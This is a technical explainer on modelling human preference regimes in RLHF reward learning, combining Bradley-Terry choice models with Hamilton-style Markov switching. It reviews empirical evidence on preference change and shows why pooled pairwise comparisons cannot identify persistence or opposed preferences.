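# Identifying latent preference regimes from human comparisons

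## Reward models, comparisons and regime switching

A reward model is a function that scores an AI system's response by how much people will probably prefer it. Developers fit the function to comparisons, which are records of which response a person chose from two or more. They then train a language model to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual reward model has a single scoring function, so it treats everyone who supplied comparisons as sharing one fixed set of preferences, and disagreement as noise.

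A person's preferences may move between a few distinct states. Someone with two minutes before a meeting judges a long explanation differently than when revising for an exam that evening. Econometricians model systems that jump between hidden states, which they call regimes, and have mostly applied these models to economies that move between expansion and recession. If people's preferences switch in the same way, we would like to know whether we can infer their regimes, and the rule for switching between them, from a record of their choices.

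### From comparisons to rewards

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ernst Zermelo published in 1929 and that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952, according to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Write x for a prompt, y and y′ for two responses to it, and r for the reward function. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers y to y′ is

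P(y over y′) = exp(r(x, y)) / (exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y′))) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Only the difference r(x, y) − r(x, y′), the reward gap, enters the right-hand side. A gap of zero means a coin flip, a gap of 1 means a probability of 0.73, and a gap of 2.2 means 0.9. Read backwards, the formula turns choices into rewards, because the gap equals the log-odds of choosing y. A person who picks y nine times in ten has a gap of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20.

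Fitting the model means finding the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this by maximising the average of log σ(gap) over all comparisons, where the gap is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. If the reward is a weighted sum of features of the response, this is a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. In practice, developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and adjust all its weights on batches of comparisons. They then train the language model that writes the responses to increase its expected reward, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Liu and colleagues illustrate the data with a question about who is president of South Africa. One model answered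 "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the person preferred the second answer. The likelihood is computed from the prompt, the two answers and the choice, with no information about whether the person cared about the correct name or the caveat, or about their frame of mind.

For three or more responses the same idea gives the multinomial logit formula. The probability of choosing response i from a set is

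P(i) = exp(r(x, yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(r(x, yⱼ)),

where the sum runs over everything on offer. With two responses it reduces to Bradley-Terry, and when the formula is applied again to the responses that remain after each choice, it yields probabilities for full rankings (the Plackett-Luce model). One can derive it by supposing that the person adds an independent random disturbance to each reward, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and takes the highest total.

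Under the formula, the odds between two responses do not depend on what else is in the set, a property known as Luce's choice axiom. Suppose a person prefers a short answer to a detailed one with probability 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. Now add a second detailed answer that is almost a copy of the first. The odds become 9 to 1 to 1, and the predicted share of the short answer drops from 0.90 to 0.82, although a near-duplicate would hardly sway a real person who wanted brevity. Fang and colleagues note that economists call this the red bus–blue bus problem and that the model remains in use largely because it is easy to compute with. The Bradley-Terry model also imposes one consistent order on all responses, so it cannot reproduce a rock-paper-scissors pattern of preferences.

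Comparisons cannot identify the level of a reward. Adding 5 to the reward of every response leaves all choice probabilities unchanged. So does adding a different amount for each prompt, since people compare only responses to the same prompt. Analysts therefore fix the level by convention, for instance by setting one response's reward to zero. The unit is also conventional, because the model fixes the spread of the random disturbance, so a reward gap of 2.2 may reflect a strong preference or just little randomness in people's choices.

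Suppose a person has reward functions r₁ and r₂ in two regimes. Adding one constant to r₁ and another to r₂ changes no choice probability, so we cannot tell from choices whether the person is better off in one regime than in the other. The usual convention of setting one option's utility to zero is harmless only if people don't look ahead. Lewbel (2018) points out in *The Identification Zoo* that in models where they do, applying it in every period places a real restriction on their preferences.

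### What it means to identify something

Identification is the central concept in this subject. A quantity is identified if the distribution of the data determines it uniquely, so that unlimited data of that kind would reveal it. Comparisons identify the reward gap, which equals the log-odds of a choice, but not the reward level. Identification comes before estimation because no method can separate two parameter values that produce exactly the same distribution of data, however much data is available.

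The words "of that kind" matter because a parameter may be identified from one kind of data and not from another. Under Lewbel's definition, a parameter is identified if it follows from what one could learn from endless data of the kind in hand. El Zarwi, Vij and Walker (2017), in *Modeling and Forecasting the Evolution of Preferences over Time*, give an example from transport research. Suppose surveys that draw a new sample each time show that driving has fallen by 5%. Perhaps 5% of people have given up driving, or perhaps everyone drives 5% less. Larger samples of the same design would never show which had happened, but a survey that followed the same people could.

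Strict identification is often too strong a requirement. A parameter is generically identified if it is identified for all values except a set of measure zero, which a random draw would hit with probability zero. One such exception is a two-regime model in which both regimes have the same reward function. Switching then has no effect on the person's choices, so the switching probabilities cannot be recovered from the data. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, argue that generic identification is usually the right standard for models with hidden classes. Statisticians had used some of these models successfully for decades while knowing that strict identification fails. However, two regimes with nearly equal reward functions are very hard to tell apart in any sample of realistic size, even though they are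 identified in theory.

Counting unknowns is also not enough to establish generic identification. Allman and colleagues describe a model by Leo Goodman in which people belong to three hidden classes and each person answers four yes-or-no questions. The model has 14 parameters, fewer than the 15 free dimensions of the answer distribution, but the distributions it can produce fill only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter values fit the same data.

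Label switching is a harmless ambiguity by comparison. Swapping the numbers assigned to the hurried and studying regimes leaves the distribution of choices unchanged. With K regimes, there are K! possible numberings, where K! is the product of the whole numbers up to K. Allman and colleagues count a model as identified if label switching is the only ambiguity left. Analysts commonly fix the numbering with an ordering rule, such as giving number 1 to the regime with the higher probability of a short choice. The choices provide only a reward function for each regime, which the analyst interprets to give the regime a name like "hurried".

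### Hamilton's model of expansions and recessions

The standard regime-switching model comes from the economist James Hamilton's *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (1989). Stephen Goldfeld and Richard Quandt had introduced models of this type in 1973 (Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour, 2024, *MSTest*), but the field began to grow quickly with Hamilton's paper. Hamilton modelled postwar growth in US real gross national product (GNP). In his model, the average growth rate takes one of two values, depending on a hidden state of the economy, and the econometrician must infer from the growth figures when the state changed.

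In each quarter t the economy is in a regime sₜ, either 1 or 2, and growth is

yₜ = α₁ + uₜ in regime 1, and yₜ = α₂ + uₜ in regime 2.

The averages α₁ and α₂ are the state-specific parameters. The term uₜ represents ordinary fluctuations, which in Hamilton's version depend on their own last four values and follow the same law in both regimes. The regime follows a Markov chain, so the probability of next quarter's regime depends only on this quarter's. A transition matrix lists these probabilities, with one row for each current regime, and each row sums to one. Boldin (1996), in *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model Approach*, reprints Hamilton's estimates for 1952 to 1984. Growth averaged −0.36% a quarter in regime 1 and +1.16% in regime 2, and the transition matrix was as follows.

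| | Recession next quarter | Expansion next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Recession now | 0.755 | 0.245 |
| Expansion now | 0.095 | 0.905 |

If the probability of staying in a regime is p, the regime lasts 1/(1 − p) periods on average. The estimated probability of leaving is 0.245 per quarter for a recession and 0.095 for an expansion, so recessions last about 4 quarters and expansions about 10 or 11. In the long run the economy spends 0.095/(0.095 + 0.245), or 28%, of its time in recession. Hamilton did not give the model the official recession dates, and proposed that the estimated regimes could serve as an objective criterion for dating recessions. However, Boldin reproduced the estimates on revised data only with Hamilton's sample period and particular starting values for the search, which makes them a less solid basis for dating.

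Hamilton's algorithm infers the hidden regime by working through the series one quarter at a time. It starts with the current probability of each regime and uses the transition matrix to forecast the regime in the next quarter. It then uses Bayes's rule and that quarter's growth figure to raise the probability of the regime under which the figure was more likely. The updated probabilities are the starting point for the next forecast. The algorithm also accumulates the likelihood of the whole series as it proceeds. Calculating that likelihood directly would require summing over every possible sequence of regimes, and the number of sequences doubles with each quarter.

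The framework extends to more regimes. *What's Real About the Business Cycle?* (Hamilton, 2005), a later study of monthly US unemployment, used three: normal growth (about 81% of the time), mild recession (about 16.5%) and severe recession (about 2.5%). The fitted transition matrix had zeros for direct moves between normal growth and severe recession, so in this model the economy always passes through a mild recession on its way into and out of a severe one. A transition matrix can thus describe the order of regimes as well as how long they last.

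Song and Woźniak (2020) stress in *Markov Switching* that the outcome in each regime may follow any distribution, continuous or discrete. The observed series can therefore be a sequence of choices between two answers rather than a growth rate.

### A person with several reward functions

To combine the two models, let a person have K regimes, each with its own reward function r_k. At each comparison two things happen. The person's regime first moves, or stays put, according to a K × K transition matrix. The person then chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward function of the current regime:

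P(y over y′ | regime k) = σ(r_k(x, y) − r_k(x, y′)).

For three or more responses, the logit formula replaces the pairwise one. The data include the prompts, responses and choices, but not the regime. The model is therefore a hidden Markov model, which is simpler than Hamilton's model because past outcomes do not directly affect present ones.

The unknowns are the K reward functions and the switching rule, which has K(K − 1) free probabilities. If a person with two regimes answers the same question repeatedly, the model has four parameters: the probability of a given choice in each regime and the probability of staying in each regime. This basic version makes the simplifying assumptions that choices are independent given the regime and that a regime is equally likely to end after two comparisons or after twenty. It also assumes that the chain takes one step per comparison, although a real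 user might make two comparisons in a minute and the next one a week later. Finally, it assumes that switching does not depend on what the person has just read, which is doubtful for a user whose mood depends on how good the last answer was.

The closest precedent comes from transport research. El Zarwi and colleagues attached a discrete-choice model to a hidden Markov chain and fitted it to travel diaries from Santiago, Chile. The diaries covered four weeks spread over 22 months, before and after the city redesigned its bus system. Each hidden state was a preference regime, which determined which means of transport a person would consider and how much travel time and cost mattered. They found four states, which they labelled drivers, bus users, bus-metro users and auto-metro users. They let the transition probabilities depend on personal circumstances and the available transport, and found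 that people mostly stayed in the same state from one diary to the next. They also assumed that travellers disregard the future when they choose, and under that assumption the level of each regime's reward is an arbitrary convention.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) use the same choice formula, with a reward that depends on the paid rater's hidden state, such as affect or attention. They then average the choice probabilities over the distribution of states, because an ordinary reward model fits that average. Their formulas contain no transition matrix, and they propose state-dependent rating as a hypothesis to audit, without measurements of their own. They note that RLHF data usually lack direct measures of a rater's state, but often include timestamps and sometimes rater identifiers. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability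 with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) adds dynamics by treating the user's beliefs, goals and mood as a hidden state that evolves as a Markov process, while the AI system receives only text, clicks and other surface signals. In decision processes of this type, the system's actions can also change the hidden state.

### Regimes, types, drift and context

Some other sources of variation in choices are easy to confuse with regime switching. One is a preference type, a hidden group to which a person belongs permanently. In a transition matrix, a type is a regime with zero probability of leaving. If two thirds of users always like short answers and one third always like detailed ones, the population is mixed but no individual ever changes. Fang and colleagues describe the corresponding model, a mixture of several Bradley-Terry models with fixed weights. Research on raters has mostly looked for lasting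 differences tied to background, beliefs or identity. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish their proposal from this research because the same rater may judge differently under different working conditions.

Preferences may also drift. A user who learns to program may want a little less explanation every month. Time-varying versions of the Bradley-Terry model, many of them made to rank sports teams over a season, let scores change gradually, and *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) estimates these changes with few assumptions about their shape. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data* (2022) observes that much of this literature assumes smooth change, and looks for sudden breaks instead. A sudden break is still not quite a regime in the usual sense, because the old scores need never return, whereas a person with regimes returns to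 earlier preferences repeatedly. The distinction between regimes and drift is not sharp either, since a chain of many regimes with slightly different reward functions can approximate a smooth path arbitrarily closely.

Finally, a preference may depend on context available to the reward model. If the prompt contains the words "I have two minutes", one reward function r(x, y) can favour short answers to that prompt and detailed answers to others, and nothing about the preference is hidden. Whether a factor such as hurry counts as context or as a regime therefore depends on whether it is recorded, and extra measurements can change the classification. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) starts from the observation that an individual's judgements change with experience, context and goals, and adds response time as a second signal alongside the choice. A fast click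 would be an imperfect clue that the user is in a hurry.

### A user who is hurried or studying

In this example, a user repeatedly chooses between a short and a detailed answer. The user picks the short one with probability 0.9 when hurried and 0.3 when studying. From one comparison to the next, a hurried user stays hurried with probability 0.9, and a studying user keeps studying with probability 0.8. The reward gaps in the table are the log-odds of choosing the short answer.

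| | Hurried | Studying |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing the short answer | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Reward gap, short minus detailed | +2.20 | −0.85 |
| Probability of staying in the regime | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Average length of a spell, in comparisons | 10 | 5 |
| Long-run share of comparisons | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The long-run shares follow from a balance condition. Let π be the share of comparisons that the user makes while hurried. If the share is steady, it must equal the part that stays hurried plus the part that arrives from studying:

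π = 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π).

Hence 0.3π = 0.2 and π = 2/3, which leaves 1/3 for studying.

Persistence measures how strongly the present regime predicts the next. With two regimes, it is the sum of the two probabilities of staying, minus one, here 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. This is also the difference between the probability that a user who is hurried now will be hurried at the next comparison, 0.9, and the same probability for a user who is studying now, 0.2. Each further step multiplies the difference by 0.7, so a user who is hurried now will be hurried n comparisons later with probability 2/3 + (1/3) × 0.7ⁿ. That probability is 0.83 after two comparisons and 0.68 after ten, almost back at the long-run share of 2/3. The regimes would be permanent types if persistence were 1, while at 0 the user would draw a fresh regime for every comparison.

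Over a long record the share of short choices is

(2/3) × 0.9 + (1/3) × 0.3 = 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7.

This equals the persistence only by coincidence of the chosen numbers. A standard reward model that does not account for regimes would convert the 0.7 into a reward gap of log(0.7/0.3), or +0.85 in favour of short answers. The gap for the studying user has the same size and the opposite sign.

Hamilton's algorithm works here just as it does for GNP. Before any choice, the probability that the user is hurried is 2/3. If the user then picks the short answer, Bayes's rule raises that probability to 0.6/0.7, or 0.86. Applying the transition matrix gives a probability of hurry of 0.80 at the next comparison, so the chance of another short choice is 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.3 = 0.78. If the user had picked the detailed answer instead, the probability of hurry would have fallen to 0.22, and the chance of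 a short choice next time would be 0.51.

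## Do human preferences jump between states?

In the regime model, a person's preferences switch abruptly between a few distinct settings and return to earlier ones. There is plenty of evidence that people's stated preferences change, but much less evidence of returns to an earlier setting. The clearest examples of such returns come from experiments on attention in mice and people, not from studies of what people like.

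### Everyday preferences before and after an event

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks to get realistic rates of preference change for a test of AI models. In seven surveys about two weeks apart, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, such as their attitudes to spicy food, crowds and risk, on a seven-point scale. Each time, they also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, named six preferences it might affect, and rated those. At the next survey, they reported whether the event had happened and rated the six again. The dataset contains 83,024 ratings and 960 reports on planned events.

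Li and colleagues counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 past or ongoing events with complete ratings, 17.5% met this criterion (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). Based on this, they gave each life event of their simulated users a 15% chance of replacing a group of two to five related preferences, and kept preferences fixed between events. The simulated preferences therefore jump, but the model has no mechanism for restoring old ones.

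The 17.5% depends heavily on the threshold. The second and third columns below come from the study's appendix. The last column is calculated for hypothetical participants whose preferences never change. Each of their ratings is a fixed preference plus independent normal noise with the same spread for everyone, and the total is rounded to a whole point.

| Smallest move counted | Events with two to five such moves | Average size of those moves | Same share under pure noise |
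|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 1.57 | 80% |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 2.60 | 70% |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 3.64 | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 4.45 | 2% |

Noise with a standard deviation of a little over one point per rating is enough to reproduce the headline figure. With that much noise, each rating has a 13% chance of moving by three points or more, so two or more such moves are fairly common among the six ratings in an event. The average size of the moves isn't evidence of a typical jump size either, because it is about half a point above whatever threshold one picks.

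However, uniform noise fits the other rows badly. The real participants produced fewer events with moderate moves than uniform noise would produce, and about four times as many with very large ones. Large moves must therefore cluster in certain events or certain people. Perhaps only a few events change preferences, or only a few participants rate carelessly.

Deciding between these explanations would require comparing the 470 events with periods without an event. Li and colleagues left delayed and cancelled events out of their estimate, and they report neither a rate of change for those events nor a retest without an event, but their public data would allow the comparison. Participants also kept rating the event-related preferences in later surveys, so an analyst could check whether a preference that changed later returned to what it had been. The sample represents people who supply comparisons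 for a living fairly well but the general public poorly, because 86.9% of participants worked in data annotation or AI training.

### Commuters after a bus reform

The travel model of El Zarwi and colleagues has the advantage of following real choices. The Santiago diaries record the morning commutes of 220 university employees, up to five per person in each survey week. Only the first of the four weeks came before the bus reform. Between the first week and the third, the share of commutes by bus dropped from 40.6% to 18.2%.

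El Zarwi and colleagues compared models with two, three and four hidden states using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which falls as fit improves and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. The BIC was 5015 with two states, 3743 with three and 3270 with four. A different measure of adjusted fit was best with three states, and they chose four partly because those states made sense as travel habits. The BIC was still falling at the largest model they tried, so these figures don't establish that four is the right number.

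They compared the switching model's forecasts with those of two static models, one based on the first survey week and one on the last, but did not compare how well the switching model and a static one fit the data. Each static model sorts people into classes without linking one week to the next. For a future in which household incomes rise by 10%, the switching model predicted that 49% of commutes would be by public transport, against 45% and 54% for the static models. These differences are large enough to matter to a planner, but there were no later data to check the forecasts against, so we can't tell from them which model is right.

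In the fitted model, nearly 40% of the sample changed state between one survey and the next, even well after the reform. This is weak evidence that people move back and forth between regimes. Four surveys allow at most three switches per person, and nobody could return to the old bus network because it no longer existed. People in the state labelled "bus users" take the bus on every trip, so assigning someone to that state does little more than restate their observed choice. The model also includes travel time, cost, waiting and transfers, but not the severe metro crowding or unreliable bus service that followed the reform. A commuter who started driving to escape the crowds would therefore appear to have changed preferences.

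### Lapses of attention

Psychologists can record a hundred or more choices in one sitting, which makes switches far easier to detect. Guo, Zeng and Wang (2024), in *HMM for Discovering Decision-Making Dynamics Using Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, analysed choices made by 168 patients with major depression and 40 healthy controls. On each trial, participants saw a cartoon face and reported whether its mouth was short or long, a difference that was hard to see. Correct answers earned a reward three times as often for the short mouth, which encourages people to answer "short" when unsure.

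In the model, an engaged participant chooses by a logit formula based on the rewards learned so far, and a lapsed participant picks at random. A lapse is thus a regime in which the reward gap is zero. Guo and colleagues repeatedly fitted the competing models to four fifths of the data and scored their predictions on the rest. The switching model predicted better than a model with a single strategy. Participants also took longer on the trials that the switching model classed as engaged, which is independent support because the model did not use response times. Patients whom clinicians rated as more distractible also had lower engagement scores.

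The estimated switching probabilities, however, imply few returns to the engaged state within the analysed trials. From one trial to the next, patients stayed engaged with probability 99.2% and came back from a lapse with probability 2.8%. For controls, the figures were 99.7% and 1.3%. An engaged spell would then last 125 trials on average for patients and over 300 for controls, but Guo and colleagues analysed only the first 100 trials of each session. Starting engaged, about 60% of patients and 90% of controls would switch at most once in those 100 trials. A model in which people tire and never recover might fit nearly as well.

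Bian, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments*, returned to the same task and added response times to the model. The probability of staying engaged hardly changed. The probability of coming back from a lapse rose to 10.95% for patients and 20.98% for controls, which shortens the average lapse from 36 trials to 9 for patients and from 77 to 5 for controls. Controls now recover faster than patients, reversing the earlier result. These estimates are still very imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for controls' return probability runs from almost zero to 99%. Bian and colleagues argue that choices alone often contain too little information to estimate a mixture of strategies reliably. When they simulated participants whose true state they knew, a switching model that used only choices classified about 80% of trials correctly,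 and adding response times improved its accuracy.

The strongest evidence for recurring states comes from *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making* (Ashwood et al., 2022), which analysed experiments with both mice and humans. Ashwood and colleagues fitted a hidden Markov model in which each state is a different rule for turning what the subject perceives into a choice. In one state, subjects were engaged and relied heavily on the stimulus. In several others, their choices were biased and full of errors. A strategy typically lasted for tens to hundreds of trials, and subjects often switched several times within a session. Because there are so few states, subjects who switch that often will usually return to one they were in before. Ashwood and colleagues present the result as evidence against the common assumptions that a subject uses one consistent strategy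 and that strategies evolve slowly.

Other work on mice links such states to physiology. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* reports an experiment in which mice were trained on a running wheel with long pauses between trials, so that they ranged from drowsy to highly aroused. It again found switches between several performance states. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* cites earlier findings that mice rely on different neural circuits in different states. States that appear in physiology as well as in choices are less likely to be artefacts of the statistical model.

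These tasks have correct answers, though, and the states mostly differ in how well the subject applies a rule. The experiments make it plausible that a paid rater alternates between reading the responses and clicking through them, but none tests whether the same person also alternates between two reward functions, preferring brevity under one and detail under the other.

### Asking the same question twice

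Showing people the same pair again is a direct way to look for instability in their comparisons. Developers seldom do this, and the most widely used preference datasets contain too few repeats to measure instability. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small retest in which ten participants chose between the same pairs of responses three days after their first session, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response as before in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

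A fixed preference can produce a disagreement rate of 32%, so the rate alone doesn't show that preferences change. If a person picks a given response with probability p on every occasion, independently, two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 at p = 0.8. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a constant reward gap of 1.39 gives p = 0.8 and would therefore produce the observed rate. The lower agreement on slight preferences is also consistent with a fixed preference, because a smaller gap makes choices more random.

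If a user switches between regimes, they become less likely to repeat a choice as the time between the two answers grows, which wouldn't happen if their choices varied only through noise. The hurried or studying user from the previous section would repeat a choice 69% of the time on the very next comparison, when the regime has probably not changed, but only 58% of the time after a long gap. A user whose probability of picking the short answer stays at 0.7 would repeat a choice 58% of the time at any gap. A retest at a single interval, like the one after three days, can't show this decline.

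*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines unplanned repeats in PRISM, a dataset in which people score AI responses from 0 to 100. It identifies 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges in which the same person scored both. In 136 of these pairs (19.9%), the scores differed by at least 15 points, and in 44 of those 136 the exchanges were identical. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

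Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 identical cases as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no opinion but must give one, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. These shares do not show how common either is among ratings in general, because all 44 cases were selected for inconsistency. The classification also rests mainly on the content being rated. For example, they counted very different scores for a greeting as a non-attitude because a greeting gives no basis for an opinion. But a rater whose standards vary from day to day could produce the same scores, and detecting this would require checking the person's other ratings from each day.

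Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not fully explain the inconsistencies, because they persisted among people who passed attention checks. In PluriHarms, a second dataset with ratings of harm, less consistent raters gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average. The researchers take this as a sign that the inconsistency is not symmetric noise. Part of the gap may come from the scale, because someone who scores most prompts near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

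### Construction, drift and single breaks

The idea of constructed preferences goes back to psychologists such as Paul Slovic, who argued in 1995 that people often have no ready-made ranking to consult and instead build a preference when asked, from whatever considerations seem relevant. Ghafouri and colleagues recount that people may choose A over B and yet give B the higher score, and that they respond differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10% mortality rate. The political scientist John Zaller gave a related account, in which a person holds many considerations at once and samples from those that are salient.

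Sampling of this kind is close to a regime model with zero persistence, in which the person draws a new regime for every comparison. Recurring regimes differ in that they carry over between unrelated questions. For example, a user in a hurry who chooses a short answer about history should be more likely to choose a short answer about cooking a minute later. If instead the wording of each question determines which considerations come to mind, the two choices won't be linked in this way, but rewording a question will change the answer. PluriHarms includes pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, and 16.7% of the ratings on these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help with overriding a reactor's safety controls 100 in one phrasing and 0 in another. An experimenter could measure both effects by randomising the wording and order of questions.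 But if a cue lasts, as a worrying news story might, people construct similar preferences for as long as it stays on their minds, and no statistical test would distinguish the result from a regime.

A person's return to an earlier preference does not rule out gradual drift. In *Pairwise Comparisons with Flexible Time-Dynamics*, Maystre, Kristof and Grossglauser (2019) model each option's score as a Gaussian process, a random function of time. They built the model for sports results but consider it equally relevant to human preferences. The analyst chooses how strongly the score at one moment predicts the score at another. Depending on that choice, the score can wander with no tendency to return or fluctuate around a fixed mean. Under the mean-reverting version, a person can leave an earlier preference and later return to it without having any regimes.

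Intermediate probabilities can help distinguish jumps from drift. A person whose preferences drift around a mean spends much of the time near it, whereas the hurried or studying user picks the short answer with probability 0.9 or 0.3 and never 0.7. Detecting this difference requires many comparisons per spell. With only ten, the share of short answers has a standard error of about 0.15 when the true probability is 0.7, so many spells from a drifting person would have a share near 0.9 by chance. A regime also changes the whole reward function at once, so preferences about length, tone and caution should all shift at the same comparison. Such coincidences would be rare in the model of Maystre and colleagues, where each score follows its own independent path.

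A single break is as abrupt as a regime change, but the earlier preferences do not return. The method in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data* cuts a sequence of comparisons into segments and fits separate Bradley-Terry scores to each. It applies a fixed penalty per segment, so it adds a break only where the improvement in fit exceeds the penalty. A theorem guarantees that the method locates the breaks if the length of the shortest segment, multiplied by the square of the smallest jump, is large enough. A jump half the size therefore needs segments four times as long. The method does not link the segments, so an analyst who suspects regimes would have to compare the fitted scores afterwards. If a user alternates between two regimes, any third segment will resemble the first, which will not happen if the user has permanently gone off long answers.

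Survey frequency matters as much as study length for detecting preference regimes. The seven surveys in the study by Li and colleagues could show a preference changing and coming back, but only if the regimes lasted for weeks. A regime that lasts an hour has usually ended long before the next survey, so switches between such short regimes would be indistinguishable from noise in the ratings.

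## What pooled comparisons can and cannot reveal

Pooled comparisons don't record who made each choice or in what order. Fitting an ordinary reward model doesn't require this information, but it would be very useful to an analyst looking for regimes.

Suppose we draw one comparison at random from the pool. It comes from regime k with probability πₖ, the long-run share of that regime, so

P(y over y′) = Σₖ πₖ σ(rₖ(x, y) − rₖ(x, y′)).

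The switching rule affects pooled choice probabilities only through the share of comparisons made in each regime. A population of permanent preference types with the same shares and reward functions therefore has exactly the same choice probabilities as a user who switches. For example, the hurried or studying user has a persistence of 0.7 and makes two thirds of comparisons in a hurry. A user who leaves hurry with probability 0.3 and studying with probability 0.6 has a persistence of only 0.1 but makes the same share in a hurry, as does a population in which two thirds of people are always in a hurry. Pooled comparisons therefore cannot identify persistence, or even show that anyone switches. At best, they identify the reward functions and the shares.

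### Opposed regimes cancel out

Even that can fail. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, give a very short proof. Suppose half of the choices come from a reward function r and the other half from its negative, −r. If the reward gap between two responses is z under r, people choose the first response with probability σ(z) in one regime and σ(−z) in the other. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the pooled probability is

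½σ(z) + ½(1 − σ(z)) = ½.

This holds for every pair of responses and every r. Even unlimited two-option comparisons could not distinguish two camps with strongly opposed preferences from a population that is indifferent to everything.

The shares need not be equal for the problem to arise. Let s = σ(z) be the probability of choosing the first response under r, and suppose 70% of choices come from r and 30% from −r. The pooled probability is

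0.7s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.4s.

Now suppose instead that people follow r 40% of the time and flip a coin otherwise. The pooled probability is

0.4s + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 + 0.4s.

The two populations produce identical data on every pair but call for different assistants. An assistant that maximises r gives people what they least want 30% of the time in the opposed population, but harms nobody in the coin-flipping one. The lapses in the attention experiments were coin-flipping regimes, so pooled ratings may not show whether some raters were tired or wanted the opposite.

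An analyst could still notice that a single reward function fits the comparisons poorly. Suppose response A's reward under r is 2.2 higher than B's, and B's is 2.2 higher than C's. In both populations, people choose A over B 66% of the time, and B over C equally often. The Bradley-Terry model adds the log-odds, so it predicts that people choose A over C 79% of the time. The actual figure is under 70%, because 0.3 + 0.4s cannot exceed 0.7. The analyst can infer from this misfit that the pool is a mixture, but cannot tell what it mixes.

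### The half of the distribution that two-option choices miss

The cancellation is a special case of a general limit. Suppose a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features, such as length and accuracy, and let the vector of weights w vary across people or regimes with density f(w). If d is the difference in features between two responses, the pooled probability of choosing the first is

P(d) = ∫ σ(w·d) f(w) dw.

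We can split any density into an even part, which is the same at w and −w, and an odd part, which changes sign:

f⁺(w) = (f(w) + f(−w))/2 and f⁻(w) = (f(w) − f(−w))/2.

Because σ(w·d) and σ(−w·d) sum to one, the even part contributes exactly ½ to the integral, whatever its shape. Hence

P(d) = ½ + ∫ σ(w·d) f⁻(w) dw,

and two-option data can identify only the odd part. *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models* (2009) reaches the same conclusion for a related family of models in which the weights lie on a sphere.

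The odd part is enough to recover the average weights, because an average changes sign when all the weights do. The variance does not change sign, so it also depends on the even part. Two-option data can therefore show what people want on average while leaving open how much their preferences vary, which an analyst looking for regimes wants to know.

How much remains unknown depends on how many people or regimes have exact opposites. At each w, the odd part gives the surplus of people with weights w over people with weights −w. Any distribution that fits the data must contain this surplus, and any symmetric distribution can make up the remaining probability. In the 70/30 example, the surplus is 40% at r. The remaining 60% could be 30% at r and 30% at −r, an even split between some unrelated reward function and its negative, or all coin-flipping.

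If nobody has an exact opposite and nobody is completely indifferent, the surplus already adds up to 100%. Two-option data then identify the whole distribution, provided that the weights are bounded and the features vary enough to determine the odd part. If everyone prefers fewer factual errors, for example, then nobody is completely indifferent, and nobody has an exact opposite because opposites would disagree on the sign of that weight. *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models* also adds a restriction to get from the odd part to the full distribution.

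The failure therefore requires a coincidence when there are only a few regimes, but it is typical when preferences vary smoothly. If people's weight on brevity follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, about 16% of people prefer longer answers. Each of them can be paired with someone who prefers shorter answers equally strongly, so two-option data leave about 32% of the distribution undetermined.

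### Two regimes and a fixed list of responses

Many results on mixtures are for models without features, in which each item on a fixed list has its own reward in each regime. Fang and colleagues call these mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze". With n items and two regimes, there are n − 1 reward gaps per regime and one mixture share, or 2n − 1 unknowns. Pairwise comparisons give one probability for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Four items therefore give too few probabilities (6 for 7 unknowns), but five might give enough (10 for 9).

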